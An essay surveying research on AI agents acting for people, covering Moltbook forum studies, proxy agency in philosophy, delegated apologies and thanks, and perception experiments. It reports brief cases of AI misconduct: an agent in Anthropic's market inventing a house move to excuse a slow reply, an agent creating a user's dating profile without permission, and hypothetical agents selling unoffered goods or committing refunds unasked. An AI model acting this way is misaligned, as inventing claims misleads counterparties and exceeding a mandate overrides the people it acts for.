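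### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents could post, comment and vote, while people watched. Within days the agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos against humanity. If AI agents take account of one another even when no task forces them to, it should be visible on Moltbook.

Agents on Moltbook mostly didn't reply to one another. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 active accounts wrote about 115,000 comments, 93.5% of which got no reply. About a third of all messages were exact copies of others. Holtz asks whether this was social at all, or whether many accounts were just reacting to the same popular posts, much like Weber's people who all open their umbrellas when it rains. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*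 (2026), a comparison with Reddit published in August, also describes mostly one-way broadcasting on Moltbook, whereas Reddit's users answered one another much more often.

The figures on reciprocity, the share of links between accounts that go both ways, are less settled. Holtz found 19.7%, while Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found 1.09% over two weeks. Li counted only comments on posts, whereas Holtz also counted replies to comments. Li's period also included a flood of spam in which four accounts posted roughly a third of the comments, and one-way spam lowers reciprocity. The two also used different ranges for human networks, 30–70% for Holtz and 20–30% for Li, and Holtz's figure is just below Li's range. The lack of replies is therefore firmer evidence than either reciprocity figure.

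Studies also disagree about whether the accounts influenced one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that accounts hardly changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the accounts they dealt with. They call this "interaction without influence". If they are right, much of the activity lacked even causal influence, which Weber thought was not enough for social action. But *MoltNet* (2026), which covers 148,000 AI agents over a month, reports that the agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities, though with little real dialogue. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that Moltbook shares many statistical regularities with human communities, such as a few accounts producing much of the activity. This is weak evidence of anything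 social because, as Holtz notes, similar patterns arise in many non-social networks.

People also steered the accounts far more than the first headlines suggested. Owners write files that set an AI agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens the result to "a programmable persona". A security flaw also let people post directly under any AI agent's name. Ning Li tried to use the timing of posts to estimate how often owners stepped in. The software behind most accounts activates an AI agent at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person prompted it. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours score about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours score about 1.3. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts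 as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, including Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous account.

These percentages are rough. An AI agent that wakes every four hours but posts only when it finds something to respond to will look irregular even if nobody prompts it. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their AI agents. But the paper contradicts itself about whether the irregular or the regular accounts returned first, so the check offers little support. Even the accounts Li counts as autonomous followed files that people had written. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) accordingly treats the forum as "a hybrid human–AI system".

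The view that only the principals act therefore fits Moltbook's most famous episodes fairly well. People can also grant a licence by mistake, as many commentators did when they treated the accounts as founders of a religion before anyone had checked who was writing. But Moltbook is a poor guide to the desk sale, because an AI agent on a forum can ignore everyone else and still do what its owner asked, whereas one selling a desk must respond to bids. Every deal in Anthropic's market needed agreement from both sides.

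### A sociology of artificial agents

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim was more interested in collective patterns than in what each actor meant. He defined social facts as regularities that exist outside any individual and constrain what individuals do. A native language is an example, since no speaker invented it and each must use it to be understood. Bülbül's *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) proposes a new field to look for such regularities among AI agents. An "artificial social fact" would be a pattern that arises when AI agents interact repeatedly, that no single agent's behaviour explains, and that then shapes how others behave. Bülbül's main evidence is an experiment in which language models came to share naming conventions without a central authority. Earlier that year, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) had called for a "sociology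 of machines" in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, partly because existing social theories assume that the actors are human.

The proposal is attractive because researchers could pursue it without deciding whether AI agents have minds. But Bülbül concedes that it may be too early to call these patterns social facts in Durkheim's sense, and there are several reasons to agree.

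AI agents may behave alike because of something they had in common before they met. Ferrarotti and colleagues stress that language models start with a lot of social knowledge from training, so copies of one model could share a habit without learning it from each other. Shared instructions can have the same effect. Ning Li found the phrase "my human" in the instructions that Moltbook supplied to AI agents. Holtz found the phrase in about 9.4% of Moltbook messages and thought it had apparently emerged as a cultural norm.

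Social facts also tend to outlast the people who live under them. Of 629 accounts that Ning Li first classed as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the study. Li, Li and Zhou found no lasting leaders and no shared memory, so newcomers had few ways to learn a custom. It is also doubtful that the patterns constrain AI agents as a language or a law constrains people. An AI agent that breaks a community's norms may get fewer upvotes, but it isn't clear that this harms it. The enforcement reported in *MoltNet* is the best evidence that the patterns do constrain AI agents.

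Researchers could test whether a pattern of behavior in a group of AI agents is a social fact by replacing the agents one at a time with others that run on a different model and have no instructions about the pattern. If the new agents adopted it anyway, shared instructions could not explain it, and shared training would be much less likely to.

A pattern among AI agents can also be a social fact for people, whether or not it is one for the agents. Suppose AI agents in a used-furniture market settle on about $50 for a desk. A seller who wants $65 did not set that price and has nobody to argue with about it, and if she ignores it, she probably won't sell her desk.

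## When an AI agent acts for a person, whose action is it?

The seller never chose the price of $52, but most people would say she sold the desk for $52. Philosophers of action can explain how both statements could be true. They mostly assume that whoever acts for another is a person, so we have to check each explanation before applying it to software.

### Authors and actors

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of acting for another in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. He compared a representative to an actor on a stage. The actor speaks the words, and the author owns them, much as people own goods. If the actor makes an agreement with the author's authority, it binds the author as if he had made it himself, but only within the limits of the actor's commission. If the actor only pretends to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone.

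Hobbes also thought that lifeless things could be represented, as a rector represents a church or an overseer represents a bridge. A bridge can't be an author, so the overseer's authority has to come from whoever owns or governs the bridge.

AI agents reverse this arrangement, because now a thing represents a person. The seller of the desk can still be an author, but her AI agent may not be able to. Suppose the agent also sells her chair, which she never offered. By Hobbes's rule she is not the author of that sale, since it went beyond her commission. A human go-between would then be bound in her place, but if lifeless things cannot be authors, an AI agent can't be bound and the sale has no author.

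### One action, several descriptions

An action can be a person's own even if they didn't intend every part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson with the standard conception of action, which explains action in terms of intentional action and closely links that to acting for a reason. Both held that an action is intentional only under some descriptions.

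In Davidson's best-known example, a man comes home and flips a switch. He turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. It is intentional under the description "turning on the light", because the man had a reason to do that, and unintentional under the description "alerting the prowler". Alerting the prowler is still something he did, because for Davidson an event is a person's action if he did it intentionally under at least one description.

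Joel Feinberg used the name "accordion effect" for the way we can stretch or squeeze the description of an action. If a man flips a light switch and alerts a prowler, we can say that he moved his finger, lit the room or alerted the prowler. Each description includes more of the results than the last. But there are limits. If the prowler decides to burgle the house next door instead, nobody would say that the man burgled his neighbour.

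### Where the stretching stops

The stretching normally stops at another person's free choice. The prowler had his own reasons for trying next door, and an explanation of the burglary starts with them. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré emphasized this idea in their work on causation. Feinberg thought they overstated it, since people can cause one another's voluntary acts, for example by persuading or paying them.

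Who performed an action is also a separate question from who is to blame for it. Olle Blomberg's *Moral Responsibility for Another’s Free Intentional Action* compares a man who shoots his enemy with one who brings about the killing through another person's free choice. Blomberg argues that using a free agent instead of a gun does not in itself affect how blameworthy the man is. One can accept this and still deny that the second man shot anybody.

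An AI agent's choice has some of the features that make a person's choice stop the accordion effect. The buyer's AI agent compared several desks and picked one, and a different model might have picked another. But the buyer's agent was pursuing the buyer's goal and had no evident goal of its own. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including representing one's surroundings, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. They note that people still set most of AI agents' goals, leaving the agents free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

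One of their examples is a driverless taxi whose passenger names only a destination. If the car takes a bridge, the passenger has crossed the bridge, even if she didn't know the car would take that route. If a hacker sends the car to another city, we would say that the car took her there, not that she went. So when an AI agent makes a choice that serves the goal its principal set, we can probably still count the result as something the principal did. This could change if AI agents begin to choose their own final goals.

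The accordion effect alone can't settle whose action it is, because it applies to too many people. The engineers who trained the model also helped bring about the sale of the desk, but they didn't buy it. We need to explain why the buyer counts as having bought the desk when all he did was write a short brief.

### Acting through a proxy

Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017) gives the most developed answer. He starts from the fact that some verbs apply only to the person who does the thing directly. If someone else butters your bread, you haven't buttered it. But you can sell a house by having someone else sign the papers, provided certain conditions hold.

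The most important condition is authorisation. The principal gives someone the power to do certain things in her name, and only those things count as hers. Ludwig thinks that an owner's authorisation is part of what makes her lawyer's signature a sale, not just a cause of the sale. Similarly, painting a wall blue is what colouring it consists in, not a cause of its being coloured. A court-appointed guardian may trade a child's assets, but we don't say that the child buys and sells, because the child authorised nobody.

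The employees in Anthropic's office market did authorise their AI agents. They volunteered, explained what they wanted, and knew that they would have to hand over real goods. When AI agents act in a chain, it is less clear whether the person has authorised all of them. Ludwig holds that a proxy can appoint further proxies only if the principal has given it that power. The man who wants his piano gone by the weekend has probably never considered whether his AI agent is allowed to bring in two others.

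The people on the other side must also understand how dealing through a proxy works and know that this one has authority. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel and honoured the deals from only one run. In the other three, AI agents wrote the same sorts of messages, but nobody bought anything. The messages in the real run counted as purchases because people had agreed to treat them that way.

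This condition often fails on the open web. Few AI agents disclose a verified identity, so a shop may mistake one for the customer herself. The purchase would probably still count as hers, but only because the shop thinks it is dealing with her directly.

Finally, a proxy needs a recognised role, and this is the hardest condition for an AI agent to meet. Ludwig builds on the idea of a status function, a job that a thing can do only because people jointly accept that it has that job. A $20 bill and a chess rook both have status functions. A proxy has a status *role*, so she must also accept the job and use her own agency to do it. Garcia-Godinez (2026) likewise insists in *Proxy Responsibility* that proxies are autonomous agents, not instruments. By this standard, a dog can't be its owner's proxy. An AI agent may write that it is happy to represent someone, but this is acceptance only if the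 software means something by it, and nobody knows whether it does.

One way around the difficulty is to keep the status function without requiring the AI agent to accept a role. A royal seal cannot accept a role, but a document that bears it can still commit the king. People could likewise agree that the word "deal" from a certain account commits a certain person. The act would then be the principal's even though the AI agent is not a proxy. The comparison is imperfect because a person decides which documents to seal, whereas an AI agent can itself choose which deals to make.

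Ludwig does allow proxies to make choices. Suppose an investor gives a broker power of attorney and tells her to use her judgement. He is intentionally handling his investments through her. He also counts as buying the particular shares she picks, though not intentionally. The broker does intend to buy them, so someone meant each purchase to happen. If AI agents have no intentions, a person who uses one can end up buying shares that nobody meant to buy.

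### Speaking through a proxy

AI agents also make claims as they bargain. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig applies his account to spokespeople such as Kevin Lewis, who in 2017 read out a statement in which Barack Obama denied ordering surveillance of any American citizen. Obama asserted this through Lewis, who asserted it on his behalf. The principal needn't be awake when the spokesperson speaks. If the statement had been a lie, it would have been Obama's, whatever Lewis believed.

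Lewis had a script, but many spokespeople choose their own words. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) follow the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn in distinguishing these cases. A thin proxy only relays a script. A thick proxy interprets her principal, and so makes her own claims about what the principal thinks. She therefore needs what any other speaker needs, including an understanding of what she says and, for Butlin and Viebahn, something to lose if people stop believing her.

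Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are neither thin nor thick proxies. Calling them thin ignores how they explain, defend and retract what they have written, and calling them thick assumes abilities that critics say they lack. Williams and Bayne also object that an ordinary conversation with a chatbot has no obvious principal. An AI agent that sells a desk for someone does have a principal, but the choice between thin and thick is still awkward, since nobody gave the agent a script for describing the desk.

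Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day is doing part of what adults do when they assert something, with a partial grasp of the words. Williams and Bayne cite experiments in which researchers found patterns inside language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting these patterns made the models treat false statements as true. By analogy, we could call an AI agent a proto-proxy. That seems a fair description, but it leaves open how much ability a proxy needs before its words count as someone else's.

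Ludwig does offer a test for how much of a thick proxy's speech belongs to the principal. The principal asserts the gist of what she authorised. She can disavow anything she did not authorise, and any detail more specific than what she had in mind. For example, few people held the Trump administration to its spokesman Sean Spicer's remark that Hitler had not used chemical weapons. By this test, the seller of the desk did not assert that it was solid oak, because she wanted a description but did not intend to say anything about oak.

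The AI agent in Anthropic's market that blamed a slow reply on moving house is a stranger case. A spokesperson who says "I" normally means herself. If Lewis had said that neither he nor any official under him had ordered surveillance, people would have assumed he meant himself. But an AI agent has no house to move into, and Anthropic thinks the model invented the story while playing a person online. Whether "I" meant the agent or the person it acted for, neither was vouching for the claim.

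On Ludwig's account, a person can therefore buy particular things she never intended to buy, but she usually hasn't asserted something she never intended to say. He makes an exception where a principal gives someone the power to commit her by speaking, as with some lawyers. The difference makes sense because an assertion presents something as what the speaker believes, whereas a purchase mainly settles who owns what, and other people rely on it whatever the buyer had in mind. So the seller sold the desk through her AI agent, but she did not assert the false claim that helped to sell it.

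### The duplicate snowboard

The employee in Anthropic's market whose AI agent bought him a duplicate snowboard had briefed the agent in one short interview. How much of the purchase was intentional depends on what he had asked for. The table lists three possible mandates and whether he would have bought the snowboard intentionally under each description.

| Description of what he did | "Buy things I'd like" | "Buy me a snowboard" | "Buy the snowboard in this listing" |
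|---|---|---|---|
| Bought something through an AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bought a snowboard | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bought that particular snowboard | No | No | Yes |
| Bought a duplicate of his own snowboard | No | No | Only if he recognised it |

A more specific mandate makes the purchase intentional under more descriptions. But even the most specific mandate may not make buying a duplicate intentional, because a person can pick an item himself without noticing that he already has one at home.

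If he had described his snowboard and told the AI agent not to buy another like it, the purchase would have been outside the mandate, and neither Hobbes nor Ludwig would count it as his. Prohibitions therefore reduce what a principal does at all, whereas instructions about what to buy add to what he does intentionally.

When an AI agent bought its principal a snowboard like one he already owned, the purchase was probably his, because his mandate was as loose as "buy things I'd like". Anthropic pointed out that the agent had modelled his taste very accurately. He still had good reason to be annoyed, since a friend shopping for him would probably have asked first. But people do buy spares and presents, so not every shopping mandate implicitly rules out buying what the principal already owns, and the seller had no way of knowing what he owned.

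His colleague Mikaela gave her AI agent a task that could hardly go wrong in this way. She told it to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. She intentionally bought a present of the agent's choosing, and since she had no preference about what it was, the ping-pong balls couldn't be a mistake from her point of view.

One objection to calling the snowboard purchase the employee's action is that he didn't know about it when it happened. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, philosophers often observe that people are immediately aware of what they are doing and what they are trying to achieve. The employee had that awareness when he briefed his AI agent, but he had to find out about the snowboard afterwards, as anyone else would. But this objection is too broad, because it would also imply that the investor never buys the shares his broker picks. Ludwig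 accepts that principals often don't know what their proxies are doing for them.

Approving an act afterwards can change who owns it, but not what anyone intended at the time. Ludwig says that a principal who later endorses his proxy's words stands behind them as if he had intended them, but doesn't "rewrite history" so that he had intended them all along. If he knows what the proxy said and lets it pass, his silence will often count as endorsement. Hobbes likewise thought that people who had lost their reason could become authors of what their guardians had done for them, if they recovered and judged it reasonable. When the employee took the snowboard home, he knowingly accepted a duplicate, but that was a separate action.

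Approving the deal beforehand can change what he intends, but only as far as he pays attention to what he is approving. If he had looked at a photograph of the snowboard and said yes, he would have bought that snowboard intentionally. But if he had only tapped "approve" on a line that read "sports equipment, within budget", he would have intentionally bought some sports equipment, but not that particular snowboard.

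### The principal's act, a shared act or nobody's

The simplest conclusion is that the purchase was the employee's own act. This fits how people talk, and it lets the seller say who bought the snowboard. But those who accept it have to give up the idea that people generally know and intend what they do in some detail. They also have to either drop the requirement that a go-between be an agent who accepts the role, or explain how a mere instrument can choose between snowboards.

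Another possibility is that the employee and the AI agent shared the act. Garcia-Godinez thinks that every action through a proxy consists of two events, the authorisation and the execution, and that the principal and the proxy both help to make up the action. This would explain why the details came from the AI agent. But he requires both events to be intentional, so his account covers AI agents only if they have intentions. We could instead require only goal-directed behaviour. Chai and Railton are willing to grant a robotic vacuum cleaner some degree of agency on that basis, and by the same standard the vacuum cleaner and its owner would share the act of cleaning the floor. The shared-act view is reasonable for anyone who thinks that AI agents have intentions, but anyone else who adopts it has to accept that something can participate in an action without intending anything.

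Quite possibly nobody had a reason for choosing that snowboard, but the purchase can still be someone's act. Davidson's point about the prowler applies here too, since an act that is unintentional under one description can still be someone's act if it is intentional under another. If we said that nobody bought the snowboard and the purchase was simply an event, we would have to accept that it changed hands for money without a buyer. We might have to say the same of shares that an investor's software buys while he is asleep.

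For acts within the mandate, the first conclusion is the best of the three, provided we don't claim that the principal intended the details. For acts outside it, such as the sale of the chair, the third is more plausible. Hobbes and Garcia-Godinez both hold that a human proxy who exceeds the mandate becomes the author of what he does, but an AI agent probably can't. Someone may still be liable for an act that has no author. Garcia-Godinez distinguishes authorship of an act from ownership of its consequences, and a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that was not his own act.

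Much therefore depends on where the mandate ends, and a mandate of a few sentences seldom makes that clear. Ludwig observes that vagueness about a spokesperson's authority is useful to the principal, who can later change the account of what was authorized. People who use AI agents will be tempted to do the same. If the desk had sold for $69, the seller would probably have told her friends that she had negotiated well, but at $41 she might have said that the AI agent had misunderstood her.

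## Are there things a person cannot do through an AI agent?

Suppose the seller scratches the desk while helping the buyer load it into his van, and her AI agent sends him an apology. She sold the desk through the AI agent, but he may well feel that she hasn't apologised. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher (2018) retells a similar example from the political philosopher Michael Sandel, in which a best man gets someone else to write his speech. This seems disrespectful even if the speech is good.

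### Eight acts that seem to need the person

Delegating an act might spoil it because the effort itself conveys the message, because the speaker must hold the attitude that the words express, or because the law requires the person to act personally. The table gives the main reason for each of eight acts and a stand-in that people already use.

| Act | Why delegation might fail | Existing stand-in |
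|---|---|---|
| Thanking | The effort is much of the message | A secretary who writes thank-you letters |
| Consoling | The effort and the company are much of the comfort | A sympathy card with a printed verse |
| Apologising | The offender must regret the wrong | An ambassador who apologises for a state |
| Courting | The suitor must be interested | A matchmaker, or a friend who ghostwrites love letters |
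| Promising | The promiser must intend to keep the promise | A broker who makes contracts |
| Consenting | The person must be willing | A relative who decides for an unconscious patient |
| Voting | The law demands the voter | A proxy voter, in British elections |
| Making a will | The law demands the person's own decision | Someone who signs at the person's direction |

The law often requires less of a person's own involvement than it seems to. English law lets someone else sign a will if the person making it is present and tells them to, and the will can let trustees choose among the heirs. Montana allows a couple to marry with neither present, provided that one of them lives in the state or is serving in the armed forces. When Napoleon married Marie Louise in Vienna in 1810, he was in France. Her uncle stood in for him but didn't choose the bride. Similarly, a British proxy voter is supposed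 to vote for the candidate the absent voter has chosen. A legislature could let an AI agent cast a vote on the same terms. Letting the agent pick the candidate would be a bigger change, because elections are meant to count what voters think.

*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) classes thanking and apologising as expressives, which convey an attitude, and promising as a commissive, which commits the speaker to something. Commitments are easier to make through a go-between. If a seller's AI agent promises delivery on Saturday and has authority to do so, the buyer can hold the seller to that promise even if the seller never read the message. A promise the AI agent makes on its own behalf is worth much less. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which is about AI agents that promise what they can't deliver, includes instructions for an assistant not to offer to do anything later, because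 it runs again only when the user writes. A promise to stand by a friend through an illness also means little if the person who supposedly made it doesn't know about it.

Whether a person can consent through an AI agent depends on what she is consenting to. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, argues that a responsible AI agent must accommodate the wishes of its own users and, through other agents, those of their users. An agent could give a person's consent to sharing a calendar or a photograph, because she can set rules in advance, but it couldn't give her consent to sex, which depends on what she wants at the time and which she can withdraw at any moment.

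### Apologies

The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of the most serious kind of apology, which he calls a categorical apology. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) use the list to argue that chatbots can't really apologise for their own mistakes. A chatbot can write that it understands how frustrating an error must be, but it feels no sorrow or guilt, and it isn't the kind of moral agent that can take responsibility.

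An AI agent that apologises for its principal is in a better position, because the principal can supply what the software lacks. Most of Smith's features concern what the apology says and whether it reaches the victim. The apology should, for example, acknowledge the facts, accept responsibility and name the harm. An AI agent could write all this, perhaps better than the offender would. The remaining features concern the offender, who must be the one responsible, be sincere, feel something like sorrow or guilt, and commit to not repeating the wrong.

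If the seller feels bad about the scratch and tells her AI agent to say so and offer $10, the buyer has received an apology from her, though a rather weak one. If the AI agent reads his complaint, then apologises and offers $10 without telling her, it may have committed her to paying, provided its mandate covers refunds. But she hasn't apologised, because nobody regrets the scratch, unless she later reads the message and means it.

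An ambassador's apology seems to be a counterexample, since a state has no feelings. But people want such apologies largely because a state can admit what it did, accept responsibility and pay. This explanation fits an experiment in *When the Underdog Apologizes* (2026), which tested an apology that representatives made on behalf of Roma people. Average trust was higher among participants who received the apology than among those who did not (2.85 against 2.56), but forgiveness was about the same (3.85 against 3.78). This is only weak support, because an apology between ethnic groups differs in many ways from one between states or between two people.

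The victim also wants to know whether the behaviour will change, whoever sends the apology. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had AI agents play strategic games with one another and apologise after some outcomes. For two of the models, apologies with compensation often accompanied mutual cooperation, but across models neither friendly language nor payment was reliably associated with it. In some exchanges both sides kept defecting after the apology. So an apology between two AI agents is poor evidence of what either will do next, and it may be no evidence about the people they act for.

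### Danaher on interpersonal virtue

Danaher discusses the objection that AI assistants damage the virtues people need in close relationships. He takes it from the philosopher Evan Selinger, who wrote in 2014 about apps that text a user's partner. One of them, BroApp, sent affectionate messages so that men could spend more time with their friends. Selinger thought such apps were deceptive, because partners commit to being honest and sincere.

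Danaher finds this objection fairly weak. He replies that white lies sometimes help a relationship and that automation needn't deceive anyone. If he dictates three affectionate texts at the start of the week and has his phone send them at random times, they can still truthfully express his feelings.

That seems right about texts he dictated, but current AI agents can also write the texts and answer the replies. An agent that works from a couple's old messages might tell her he misses her on a day when he is furious with her. Danaher's defence assumes that the user directs the software, but a user who only tells it to "keep my girlfriend happy" decides very little of what it says.

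Selinger also objects that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment. Danaher takes this objection more seriously, since an AI assistant is meant to save people from thinking about things. He mainly replies that it applies to few cases. People don't mind if software splits a restaurant bill, and a text saying that one has arrived safely only needs to be true. "I love you" is harder, because sometimes the partner wants the sender's attention and sometimes sincerity is enough. Danaher advises people to keep doing such things themselves at least some of the time.

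He then points out that a man who answers "I love you too" out of habit isn't thinking about it either, yet few people object. Critics could condemn both the habit and the AI message. They could say that people control their own habits better than they control a company's software, though Danaher notes that many habits also come from outside. Or they could give habits the benefit of the doubt because they are older, which he thinks won't satisfy anyone who wants a reason. A better answer may be that the man's habit probably grew out of years of saying it and meaning it, so his partner can still learn something about him from it. She learns little from a message his AI agent writes in its first week, except that he chose to use the agent.

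Danaher concludes that people should avoid AI assistants for acts whose main value lies in conscious engagement, and can use them for other acts if they don't mislead anyone. This is sensible advice for one person, but it doesn't cover what happens when many people ignore it. *Living with AI personal assistant*, which builds partly on Danaher's work, raises the concern that members of a community may come to expect less of one another.

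### How people judge the sender

In experiments, Glikson and Asscher (2023) found that people thought an apology written with AI was less authentic and sincere, and were less willing to forgive the sender. The effect was smaller if the AI had only translated the message or corrected its grammar. Zhu and Molnar (2025) build on this study, among others, in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*.

Zhu and Molnar showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you message from a close friend, a nanny's application, a job applicant's cover letter or a colleague's feedback. ChatGPT had written all four emails, but Zhu and Molnar told participants different things about where theirs came from. The participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and diligence. Zhu and Molnar converted the ratings to a common scale where zero is average.

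| What participants heard | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Alex or AI might have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The gap between the second and last rows is 1.69 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. But participants who were told nothing rated Alex just as highly as those who knew Alex had written the message, and they didn't seem to consider AI at all.

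We can estimate from the third row how suspicious people were once the question came up. Suppose they averaged the two informed impressions, weighted by the probability *p* they gave to AI authorship. Then 0.13 = 0.39(1 − *p*) − 0.94*p*, so *p* is about 0.2. Zhu and Molnar think this is too trusting, because 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That is a bit unfair, since someone who used AI for one message may have written fifty others alone. People in the first row showed no suspicion at all, which is harder to defend.

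Molnar's 2026 summary for the University of Michigan suggests that people haven't become much warier since these data were collected in November 2024. It describes the same pattern in two experiments with more than 1,300 people, in which the messages included an apology. People who used AI at least every other day penalised a sender slightly less when they knew about the AI use, but they were no more suspicious than others when they were told nothing about it.

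The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) with 3,935 British participants. Participants thought worse of people who used AI for personal messages, such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows, than of people who used it for practical work, such as computer code or schedules. They saw the first group as lazier, less caring and less authentic. Collins adds in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that this held even when the writing was good.

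In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to rate a text's author, then told them that AI had produced or edited between 0% and 100% of the text and asked them to rate the author again. Ratings fell further when the stated share was higher. For letters to friends, including a thank-you letter and one to a friend in hospital, the rating of how caring the author was fell about half a point more per question, on a seven-point scale, than for texts such as encyclopedia entries. The study grouped an apology letter with a campaign speech instead, so the averages are weak evidence about apologies. But one participant who was told that AI had done just 10% of the apology still doubted "whether it's truly sincere".

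The Kent studies found the penalty even when users were open about using AI and had good reasons for it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, asked 547 people about a work email or a social media post, and found that they wanted senders to disclose AI use but rated them lower for it. Senders therefore have a reason to keep quiet, and recipients who aren't told will assume that a person wrote every word. This weakens Danaher's reply about deception, because an automated message may state the sender's feelings accurately and still mislead the recipient about how much effort the sender made.

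None of these studies tested full delegation. Even when Alex changed nothing, he had presumably decided to thank his friend. An AI agent that noticed the favour and sent its own thanks would make that decision for him, and people would probably judge him at least as harshly. Most of the studies also used imaginary senders, and people may judge their actual friends less harshly.

### The dating profile nobody asked for

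In February 2026 the news agency AFP reported on MoltMatch, a site where AI agents look for partners for their users. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, had signed up for OpenClaw, an AI agent that can manage calendars, shop online and send messages, according to Fortune (2026). The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) reports that Luo told the agent to join Moltbook and other platforms to see what it could do. The agent made him a MoltMatch profile and began screening potential dates. Luo said that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". He had no matches when AFP spoke to him. The Taipei Times (2026) carried the same AFP report, so the facts come from one agency's interviews.

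The mandate was loose enough that "other platforms" might include a dating site, but Luo clearly hadn't thought of one. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should check with their users, separates cases where the agent lacks a fact from cases where it lacks permission. Luo's agent lacked permission. Developers might not have caught this with their usual checklists. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven features of a task that matter for delegation, including cost, reversibility and how far success is a matter of taste, but they don't include whether the person has to do the task personally.

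Screening potential partners is also easier to delegate than courting them. Matchmakers and relatives have screened partners for centuries, and dating apps already do some of it by ranking profiles. If Luo had asked for a shortlist, he would have lost little by not reading every profile. But people court to show someone that they are interested in them. MoltMatch allowed AI agents to swipe, match, message and tip, and a woman who got a flirtatious message from Luo's agent would have learned nothing about his feelings, because he didn't know she existed. Such a message would deceive people less there than on an ordinary dating app, since everyone on the site could expect to deal with AI agents.

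AFP also found a popular profile under the name "June Wu" that used photographs of June Chong, a model in Malaysia. Chong had no AI agent, didn't use dating apps and hadn't agreed to the profile. Andy Chun, a professor in Hong Kong, thought a person had probably linked an AI agent to a fake account with her pictures. If so, this was ordinary impersonation carried out with an AI agent, and nobody on the site had authority to act for her.

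### Nature and convention

Some acts fail by their nature when the principal knows nothing about them. An apology requires regret, courtship requires interest, sincere thanks require gratitude, and consent to intimacy requires willingness at the time. No change in manners could supply these attitudes on a person's behalf. If she has the attitude, she can let an AI agent choose the words, but she can't delegate the whole act. Consent to intimacy is stricter, because a message sent earlier can't settle what she wants now. She also can't delegate keeping someone company in grief, because the other person needs her company.

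Present law is the main reason a person cannot vote or make a will through an AI agent, and a person can already make promises through one within its mandate. Much of the resistance to delegating thank-you letters and written condolences comes from a convention about effort. A letter shows care partly because it takes time, and *Sorries seem to have the harder words* notes that people likewise find apologies more sincere when they involve some sacrifice. If everyone's AI agent wrote thank-you letters, the letters would stop showing care and nobody would miss them much. People would still want to see that someone had taken trouble, but the convention could change, and they would probably use something else to show it, such as a visit or a handwritten note.

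People already accept AI-written messages because they don't suspect that AI was used, so acceptance alone would not show that a convention had settled. The clearest sign would be if Zhu and Molnar's experiment were repeated and people expected AI in a thank-you letter and thought no worse of the sender when they learned of it. People would also freely admit to using AI. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some users were willing to admit it, but one said they would "probably be ashamed". According to PsyPost, people also judge their own use of AI for a congratulatory email more kindly than their boss's use of it, and a settled convention should narrow that gap.

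There are slight signs that the convention about effort is fading. Frequent users penalise AI messages a little less, and Nakano and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant. But tolerant people may be more likely to take up AI, so researchers would have to follow the same people for several years to see whether their attitudes change. They could also tell some participants that the sender of an AI-written apology felt sorry and approved every word, and tell others that the sender never knew about it. If the convention faded, the first group should come to forgive the sender as readily as if he had written the apology himself, while the second should still feel that he owed them an apology.

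## Does acting through an AI agent enlarge or shrink a person's own agency?

Agency, as defined above, is the capacity to act for one's own reasons and to affect what happens. An AI agent helps with the second part. Without one, the seller might have left the desk in her garage for years, because answering strangers' messages is tedious. Someone with two jobs, shaky English or a dread of haggling gains even more. Delegating details doesn't usually make people less free. A house is still the architect's design even though she lays none of the bricks. A person whose AI agents deal with her landlord, her insurer and her phone company gets more of what she wants and has her evenings free for things she would never delegate.

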